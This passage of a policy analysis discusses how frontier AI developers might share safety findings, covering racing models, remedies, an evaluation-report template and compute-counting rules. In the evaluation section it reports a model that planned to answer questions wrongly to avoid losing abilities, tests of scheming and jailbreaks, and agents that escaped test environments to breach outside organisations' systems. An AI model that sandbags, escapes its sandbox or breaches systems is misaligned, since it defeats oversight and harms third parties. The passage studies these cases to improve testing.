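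Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing carries a leakage cost, because customers may hear of a firm's breaches and leave. But customers also trust a firm more when its rival is helping it prevent breaches.

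In this model the firms share some information but never all of it. When one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both. Larger firms share more, and so do firms whose products are closer substitutes. The second result comes from prices. When firm A shares information with firm B, B's product becomes more attractive, B raises its price, and A can then raise its own. Firms that compete hardest on price gain most from this, but their customers pay higher prices.

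Whether this carries over to AI depends on how customers react. If news that A, B and C exchange test results reassures business customers, all three have a commercial reason to share. If the reports mainly persuade customers that AI is dangerous, sharing hurts the firms, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that they then share nothing. Their model also assumes that firms compete on price. Frontier developers compete heavily on capability, and a rival's improvement in capability does not give A any similar relief.

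### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

The models so far assume that sharing information can harm only its owner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a case in which sharing makes a disaster more likely. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

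Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Suppose two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, with capability scores ranging from 0 to 2 and precautions from 0 to 1. The paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at 0% if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leading team that sees a rival just behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know either capability has less reason to take that risk.

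The result has an exception when teams care less about losing to each other and precautions slow them down a lot. Full information can then be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, though knowing nothing is still safest. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement needs.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion about disclosure. They model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high enough, they can hold development to the pace of safety knowledge, each knowing that the other will race if it goes faster. As in the game between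 A and B, patience makes restraint easier to sustain.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's rival sees a new model only some time after the firm has built it. If safety knowledge advances at half of full development speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Within an intermediate range of risk, restraint collapses once the delay passes a certain length. The firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access much like an employee's. Disclosure allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it, because the firms may still race however short the delay is.

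The disagreement comes mostly from what the developers can do with the information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose their precautions once, and learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they can reward rivals for restraint and punish them for lacking it over many years. A, B and C have no agreement to slow down, so *Racing to the Precipice* is closer to their position for now. They should share how to test for a dangerous ability, but avoid detailed comparisons of who is ahead. If they later agree to pace their development, an embedded evaluator could confirm that all three are keeping to the agreement without telling any of them how close the others are.

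### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has tried cooperation without penalties. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies feared that the public would blame all of them for the next accident. At the end of the 1980s, their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that every member had to accept. The programme set no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

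*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the association with other chemical companies, using factories' reports to the US government of their toxic releases between 1987 and 1996. It weighted the releases by toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and industry. Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members once the programme was running.

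This does not prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' progress, because companies chose whether to belong to the association and members may have differed in ways the data did not capture. But it is evidence against the hope that a shared reputation is enough, since the members had a common programme and reason to fear a repeat of a recent disaster, yet as a group did not improve faster than other companies. The programme concerned pollution rather than the exchange of findings, so it is better evidence about promises without penalties than about what A would put in a report. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required factories in both groups to report their releases.

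### Sharing information about copied models

AI developers have recently cooperated on something that benefits them much more clearly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, against the developer's terms of service.

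In terms of the game, b is high because if OpenAI describes how a copier operates, Anthropic can look for the same pattern among its own customers. The value of c is low because the report mostly describes the copier's behaviour and reveals little about OpenAI's next model, and the company it harms most is outside the arrangement. A's finding about its own unreleased model has none of these advantages.

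The case is consistent with the view that sharing begins where private gain is greatest, but does not establish it. The Forum had already reported in February 2026 that members were sharing vulnerabilities and jailbreaks, so they probably did not start with copying. Those exchanges also help members protect their own products, which supports the weaker claim that developers share most readily when the recipient can use the information to defend itself and the sender gives up little. Even that is uncertain, because the companies had little reason to hide their cooperation against copying and would have good reason to keep quiet about an exchange on dangerous abilities. Counts of reports by type would help settle the question, as would a single confirmed case in which a developer shared a finding that delayed its own release.

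### Comparing the remedies

**Reciprocity** is the least demanding remedy. B sends A as much detail as it receives, and temporarily suspends the exchange if it catches A withholding. In the basic game, a suspension of one round is enough if detection is certain. If the probability of detection, p, is only 10%, the suspension has to last 13 rounds, or more than three years if the developers exchange reports every quarter. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties, which members will be more willing to use.

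Permanent exclusion deters more, but it also hurts the developer that imposes it. B would lose 6 per round by excluding A, so A may reasonably expect forgiveness. The threat is more believable with three members, because B and C can go on sharing without A. Mistaken expulsions weaken the deterrent by making membership worth less. If the host body wrongly expels an honest member in 2% of rounds, the lowest workable p rises from 7.4% to about 10.7%. Continuing to send short safety warnings to an expelled member also weakens the deterrent, though doing so is probably still worthwhile. If those warnings are worth 3 per round, expulsion takes away only half as much, and p must be about 15%.

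The host body could also use financial incentives. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's actual losses, less a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if both shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Each firm would then treat the other's breaches as its own, and the charge and subsidy would cancel out on average. But the body running the scheme would have to measure losses and know how likely each firm was to suffer a breach. That is difficult for stolen customer records, and nobody could do it with any confidence for a rare AI disaster.

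**Procurement and insurance conditions** add an outside reward. A government could buy AI services only from developers in good standing with the host body, or an insurer could charge those developers less. If good standing were worth an extra 6 per round, the lowest workable p in the closer race, where c is 8, would fall from 44% to 11%. The reward has to depend on the quality of reports, because a condition that requires only membership would reward a thin report as much as a full one. The reward will have little effect on a developer that sells mainly to consumers or carries little insurance, and a government that badly needs a particular model may waive the condition.

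A **legal duty** to report is the only one of these remedies that can work on a developer with no future in the arrangement. If withholding a report has a 10% chance of being detected and disclosing it costs A 4, a fine of 40 would make disclosure worthwhile even in A's last round, provided A could still pay it. But fear of a penalty may make staff less willing to write down uncertain findings. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models regulation as a minimum level of investment in safety, also warns that weak rules can backfire. A weak reporting duty might do so if developers treated a short compulsory form as all they owed one another.

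A, B and C can reasonably rely on reciprocity for routine findings, with suspension before exclusion, but they should not rely on it for the rare finding that would make a developer lose its lead or delay a major release. A narrow legal duty suits those cases better, and procurement conditions could help until a legislature passes one. The designer can also reduce c, the loss a developer takes by reporting, by keeping commercial details off the form. In the closer race, lowering c from 8 to 4 reduces the required chance of detection from 44% to 7.4%, without any new penalty.

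## Specifying an evaluation report that another developer can use

Developer C can act on A's finding only if it can run a comparable test on its own model and interpret the result. A score alone is not enough, because the same model can score very differently depending on its version, its tools and safeguards, how many attempts it gets and whether the test works properly.

### One model with two scores

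In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs AI tests, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

The set-ups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and with it Astra had to rely on the notes it selected to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse its earlier work. The table gives the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

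| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as in harness. At equal effort, changing the harness adds 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. Effort affects scores a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other. A reader could not have guessed this pattern, since Astra did worse with low effort than with none. Cost doesn't predict the score either, because the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000.

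Many reports soon compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had already described the harness's effect on scores in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after retaining reasoning and condensing conversations let Sol solve all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

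Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the features its maker designed for it. To assess a dangerous ability, C mostly needs the second kind of result, because a capable attacker would use the best tools available. A weak harness, like too little elicitation, could cause C to miss an ability that its model has.

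Safeguards can cause the same confusion. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The wording applies that condition to Sol but leaves it unclear whether Astra was also tested without safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell whether the improvement comes entirely from the model or partly from the safeguards.

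### Ten fields for a minimum report

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to state at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpreting the result, and any conflicts of interest. Its paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is part of a series by members of an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI. A, B and C can turn most of this advice into a short form, and should add two fields that matter especially between developers: whether the model seemed to recognise the test, and what the developer did about the result.

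The table fills in the form for A's network attack. Every figure in it is invented.

| Field | A's entry | What C can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the model can take over a company network without human help | Decide whether the finding could apply to its own model |
| Model version | Checkpoint K, after safety training, with external filters off | Test its own model in the same state |
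| Access | A's own staff, who could read the model's reasoning | Judge what the testers might have missed |
| Elicitation | Common attack tools; notes kept between sessions; 50 million tokens per attempt; three weeks' work on prompts | Match the effort |
| Task set | One simulated network with 25 steps and no defenders; a program checks whether the model reaches the last step | Build or borrow a similar network |
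| Attempts | 20, all included | Plan how many to run |
| Result | 4 of 20 succeeded (20%; 95% confidence interval 8% to 42%) | Compare its own result |
| Known faults | In one success, the model used an administrator password that staff had left on the network by mistake | Check its own network for the same mistake |
| Signs of recognising the test | The reasoning mentions a possible test in 6 attempts, one of which succeeded | Look for similar remarks |
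| Next steps | A added monitoring for this kind of attack and will repeat the test with it switched on | Consider the same repair |

The checkpoint has a letter instead of a date so that rivals cannot work out A's schedule from it. A can reuse the letter in later reports, so C will know whether a new score comes from a new model or from a better test of the old one.

**The confidence interval** accounts for luck, which alone could have given A two successes or six. C can also use it to decide how many attempts to run. If C's model succeeded in 20% of attempts, C would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At 8%, the bottom of A's interval, C would need 36 (1 − 0.92^36 ≈ 0.95). Without the interval, C might stop after 14 failures and feel reassured too early.

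The form should also make clear that 20% is the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, an attacker who tried ten times against the same network would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10), and A could truthfully put either number in a headline.

Even a correct interval covers only some of the uncertainty. In an example from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. That range estimates how the model would do on other, similar questions. A ran 20 attempts on one network, so its interval estimates how the model would do on repeated attempts at that network, not on a different one. C would have learned more about the ability in general from two attempts on each of ten networks, though less about any one network.

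In the Canadian example, a second model that scored 87 would have an interval overlapping the first model's, so the gap might be due to chance and not a reason to rank one model above the other. If both models answered the same 100 questions, the evaluators should compare them question by question, which can detect a real difference even when the intervals overlap.

**Known faults** can change the result, but A should keep the affected attempt in the report. If A counts the success with the leftover password as a failure, the rate falls to 15% and the interval to between 5% and 36%. The model might have got in without the password, so neither the original rate nor the lower one is exactly right, and C needs to see both. A should also say who or what scored the attempts and how many of the scores a person checked, since automatic scoring can be wrong in the same direction for a whole class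 of answers.

**Recognising the test** matters because a model may behave better, or deliberately do worse, when it appears to be under observation. In an example from OpenAI (2025), testers told the company's o3 model that they were testing its abilities and led it to believe that it would lose some of them if it scored highly. The model's written reasoning included a plan to answer several questions wrongly to stay at 50%. Anyone who saw only the score would have underestimated the model. In A's invented report, the model succeeded in 1 of the 6 attempts where it mentioned a test and 3 of the other 14, far too few attempts to show whether suspecting a test made a difference. C would still learn that the simulated network looks artificial.

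This field depends on how much access the evaluator has to the model. A's staff could read the reasoning, but an outside tester may see only the model's answers, and then "no signs" means very little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are to give independent evaluators adequate access, for example to a model's internal activations, its reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety measures.

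**Next steps** should cover repairs, further tests and any warnings to governments, but not A's release plans. A should say whether anybody has repeated the test since the repair, because a claim to have fixed the problem is much weaker without a second result.

The form should distinguish between "not done", "not known" and "withheld" when a field is empty. If A leaves the elicitation field blank, C cannot tell whether A made little effort or is withholding a powerful technique, and the two call for opposite reactions. Outside evaluators are already arguing with developers about withheld information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property. OpenAI told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose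 whether it made major redactions. An exchange should require at least that much disclosure for each field.

The full form is for developers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers who need to know about a weakness to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted reporting tiers for biological evaluations, where even the test questions can be hazardous. When they are, A can describe how its staff wrote and checked the questions and add a harmless invented example.

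A developer should be able to send a short warning before completing the whole form. A could send the purpose, the ability and the rough strength of the elicitation within two days, mark the rest "not known", and fill in the gaps over the following weeks.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The two companies' exercise, published on 27 August 2025, is the best public example of developers trying to read each other's results. They ran the tests through the API, the interface outside programmers normally use to reach a model, and each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models that would have blocked the tests.

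OpenAI could quote reasoning text from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic also left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four OpenAI models for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing, help with misuse, and the ability to evade oversight. For most of the testing, one Claude model played the user in invented situations and another scored the results, over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on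 a sporting event, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery.

OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, or schemed (took a forbidden action or lied about it). The Claude models were strong at following the instruction with the highest authority. On factual questions without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they rarely invented answers. OpenAI's o3 gave more correct answers but also more invented ones. OpenAI ran each of 13 scheming scenarios 100 times and found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's.

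Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and their reports contain good reasons for the warning:

- Anthropic ran its main tests in a text-only harness built for Claude. OpenAI's models had to use tools in an unfamiliar format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6% of all transcripts.
- On a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often. Bowman and colleagues put most of the gap down to their own harness, which discarded the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns.
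- On a jailbreak test of 60 questions, each with about 20 variations, Claude appeared to do slightly worse than o3. When OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic scorer, which often mistook a tactful refusal for compliance.
- OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude. Such a test may miss weaknesses that only the other company's models have.

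None of these problems would be visible in a table of scores. The companies found them because the testers knew their own tools well and, for the jailbreak test, because people read the transcripts. They also exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings about how to use each other's models. The host body could copy this by letting C ask A questions about a report, perhaps without either knowing the other's name.

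OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings from the exercise mostly matched its own research priorities, though some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered areas that its own did not. Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results, but that the work took a lot of organising. They expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing and thought that publishing test materials would reach more developers. The companies ran the exercise after every model involved had been released. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1. Each company claimed that its newer model had improved on some of the problems, but the other company had not checked this.

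The two companies came close to a more formal version in 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a proposed binding agreement under which each would test the other's commercial models through the API and keep none of the other's data. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the plan excluded unreleased models. All the accounts are based on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, but they disagree about what happened next. Rai described continuing negotiations, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. Neither account describes any completed tests.

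Even if the companies had signed, the agreement would not have covered a case like A's, whose model is unreleased. The promise to keep no data could also prevent a tester from rechecking a score that someone later disputes. OpenAI discovered its scorer's mistakes in 2025 by rereading transcripts, which a tester could not do if it had already had to delete them. A sensible agreement would let the tester keep transcripts for a fixed period, under seal if necessary.

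### Government institutes running the same test

Government institutes have tried the opposite arrangement for joint testing, in which several testers evaluate one model. The network behind the Canadian advice began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. That November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

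The institutes treated these exercises mainly as a way to improve their methods, and found that apparently small choices, such as the wording of a prompt or the amount of randomness in a model's answers, could affect the results. Because anyone can download Llama, several teams could run the same model and look for the source of a disagreement in their methods. B and C lack this advantage. When C tests its own model after reading A's report and gets a different result, the cause could be the model, the method or both.

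C can narrow this down if A also reports how an older, publicly available model does on the same test. Suppose that model reaches step 9 of 25 on average when A runs the test and step 4 when C does. C then has good reason to suspect its own harness before it treats its new model's low score as reassuring. This reference run would take A little effort and reveal nothing about A's unreleased model, so it would be a good first addition to the ten fields.

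### Warning others about a broken test

A fault in a test can lead to break-ins on real systems as well as unreliable scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that its staff believed were sealed, and had then entered outside organisations' real systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both incidents and reports that METR, a non-profit research group, documented the first and is investigating the second. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the disclosure came on 30 July and that the misconfigured tests went back to April.

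The incidents had different causes. Tom's Guide describes OpenAI's agents as trying to cheat on the test, while Anthropic's environments had a connection that should not have been there. But a developer reading about either incident would want to check whether its own test machines can reach the internet, whether anyone would notice if a model used the connection, and whether the model can tell a simulated target from a real one.

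More than three months passed between the first faulty test and the public disclosure, according to Anthropic's dates. Anthropic may not have known about the fault for most of that time, and the companies may have warned one another privately once they knew. The Forum's agreement, which covers vulnerabilities and threats, would have given them a channel for doing so. Public evidence does not settle either point, so the case doesn't establish whether sharing failed. A quick warning could still be very useful in a case like this, because other developers run similar tests and could be making the same mistake at the same time.

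A fault notice is also among the cheapest things a developer can share. It reveals little about how strong the model is or when it will go on sale, and the recipient can often act on it within a day. The embarrassment may be considerable, and so may the legal exposure if the model entered someone else's system, but the technical part of the notice can leave out the victim and the damage. A could send the following:

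- the test environment, its supplier and its version;
- what the environment should have prevented and what happened instead;
- the dates between which the fault existed;
- the results that A no longer trusts;
- a quick way to check for the same fault.

The supplier's name matters because several developers may buy environments from the same contractor. If the host body sees the same supplier in two notices, it could warn the supplier's other customers. The list of doubtful results matters because a model that can reach the internet through a leak in the environment may find hints or answers there and score too high. Without the list, C might spend weeks trying to reproduce an ability that A's model never had.

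The host body should send fault notices to every member at once, and to developers outside the arrangement where it can. It has little reason to limit them to members that contribute, since a faulty test at a non-member could lead to an attack on someone who has nothing to do with AI.

### Common tests and varied ones

If A, B and C all ran the same test in the same harness, C could compare its score with A's directly. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that more standard harnesses would make future exchanges easier, and thought government institutes could help provide them. Common tests also show change over time and make it harder for a developer to pick whichever test makes its model look best.

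If developers all use the same test, they may all miss the same thing. Suppose three developers' models all have a dangerous ability, and any one test has a 60% chance of revealing it. With the same test, there is a 40% chance that nobody finds out. With three different tests that fail independently, the chance falls to about 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Real tests rely on some of the same assumptions and people, so the gain would be smaller. It also depends on developers sharing their results. If only developer A's test reveals the ability and A doesn't tell B and C, they are no better off for having used different tests.

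Shared assumptions of this kind do occur. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model can refuse a harmful request at first and give way after the user has rephrased it several times. If the industry had standardised on single-prompt tests, developers could compare their scores, but they would all miss this behaviour.

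Common tests also become less informative over time. Developers may train on the questions, by accident or otherwise, and a high score is then weak evidence of how a model will perform in new situations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends withholding a large proportion of a test rather than a small part, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for practice, and it warns that rigid standards can encourage gaming. A test can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones once they score near 100%, as Astra did in the Provider Adapter harness.

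A, B and C should therefore standardise the report before they standardise the tests. Ten common fields let C understand a test it has never seen, without obliging anyone to run it. A small set of common tests, run in a fixed harness with a fixed number of attempts, would still be useful for comparison and could take up perhaps a fifth of each developer's testing effort. Each developer could spend the rest on its own tests and on stronger elicitation. Bowman and colleagues give a reason for this division when they write that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

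The host body could hold the common tasks and release a new portion each round, since developers will see any task they run on their own machines. It should draw the tasks from all three developers, because a set written mainly by A's staff would be best at finding weaknesses in A's models. When a developer's private test uncovers a new danger, the host body can add a version of that test to the next common round. It can also retire tasks that every model now completes.

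## Counting and reporting compute

The main entry in a compute report is the total FLOP that went into a model. Two careful people can get different totals for the same training run, because they may use different formulas or disagree about which work belongs to the run.

### Two ways to count the same run

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter.

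The developer can also count from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published the inputs for both formulas. The model has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

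6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of work on H100 chips. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%, the chip count gives:

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The chip-based estimate is about 16% higher than the 3.8 × 10^25 calculated from the model's design, a figure that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also reach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Utilisation is the least certain input to the chip-based estimate, since Meta reported between 38% and 43% depending on the set-up. That range alone moves the estimate from 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25.

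Nearly half of the gap comes from the short design formula, which ignores the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. Erben and colleagues give 4.06 × 10^25 for a fuller calculation. They also compared the two methods across 23 estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, so the Llama figures agree more closely than most. They propose that developers report both totals and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which for Llama is about 4.1 × 10^25. A much larger gap would suggest that the developer had made a mistake or left something out.

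P is easy to get wrong for a mixture-of-experts model, because each token passes through only some of the parameters and P should include only those. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but a developer that counted every parameter would report 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20 times too high.

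The chip formula needs the chip's peak speed at the precision used in training. Halving the length of the numbers makes them less precise but lets the chip do arithmetic about twice as fast. If a developer trains with 8-bit numbers but looks up the chip's 16-bit speed, it will report about half the true total.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute calls the design formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip count for regulators, because checking the design formula requires the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which developers guard closely. A could reasonably send a government both totals without sending P and D separately, because the design total reveals only their product, and many combinations of model size and data give the same product.

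### What belongs in the total

A designer can borrow from three sets of counting rules, including the Forum's brief. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply to the legal threshold in the EU. Erben and colleagues wrote the third set as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, so it doesn't represent the position of the Commission or the Centre.

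The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. Erben and colleagues use a narrower test, counting only work that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model in its current state. The Forum offers a short list of principles that leaves several items undecided.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
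|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out |
| Fine-tuning (further training to adjust behaviour) | No specific rule | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning (training on the model's own successes and failures) | No specific rule | Count, but not the training of separate scoring models | Count, including attempts that the model generates for its own training |
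| Synthetic data (training material that a model generated) | No specific rule | Count unless the data is public; include rejected samples | Leave out if other models could reuse it |
| Distillation (training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output) | No specific rule | Leave out the teacher's own training | Count only the teacher's work for the student |
| Merged models | Count every part if the developer then trains them together | Count every part | Count a shared base once, then each part's own training |
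| Low-precision arithmetic | Count all operations equally | Count all operations equally | Count the operations actually performed |

**Failed runs** need a more exact definition than the table can give. If A's run crashes and A restarts it from a saved copy, the compute used before the copy was saved should count, because it shaped the final model. A can leave out only the compute used between saving the copy and the crash.

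**Reinforcement learning** can use far more compute than the parameter updates alone. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models now also learn from attempts they generate themselves, so a developer that left out the compute used to generate them could report far less than it used.

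The two European documents differ most on **synthetic data**. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Erben and colleagues leave out reusable data, partly because an auditor may be unable to tell which model generated it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data among the things to count.

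The Forum and the Commission both exclude recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result. The Commission also excludes evaluations. This makes sense for an arrangement meant to encourage testing, because counting evaluations would give a developer near a threshold a reason to test less.

### An invented run on both sides of the line

Suppose B finishes a model that took close to 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. The main training run uses 400 billion parameters per token and 30 trillion tokens. B also does the other work listed in the table, so its total depends on how far down the table it counts.

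| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Generating reusable synthetic data, unpublished | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| A branch that B discarded | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^26 |
| Training the teacher model | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.72 × 10^26 |

The Commission's counting rules give 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold. The rules of Erben and colleagues give 8.8 × 10^25, just below it. If B published its synthetic data, the Commission's total would also fall to 8.8 × 10^25, although the model would be the same.

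Measurement error has a similar effect. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8.8 × 10^25, the true total could therefore be between 6.2 × 10^25 and 1.14 × 10^26. The Forum would allow only approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, but this limit covers only shortcuts in the calculation. The Commission's 30% also covers the difficulty of predicting a run's total before it ends.

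A, B and C should report each kind of work on a separate line, with a range. A government could then apply whichever rule its law requires, and nobody would have to recalculate old reports if the definition changed. To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. That exemption suits a model far above the threshold better than it suits B's, because items of about that size determine whether B's model is above the threshold.

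### Three legal designs

**The European Union** uses the lowest of the thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and that period can start before training does. The Commission says a provider should estimate the total compute before the main training run, since it has planned and reserved the chips by then. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

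The notice needs only the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider reached it. The provider may also argue in the notice that its model is an exception, but it must prove this and meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't justify an exception, since the risk they address is still there.

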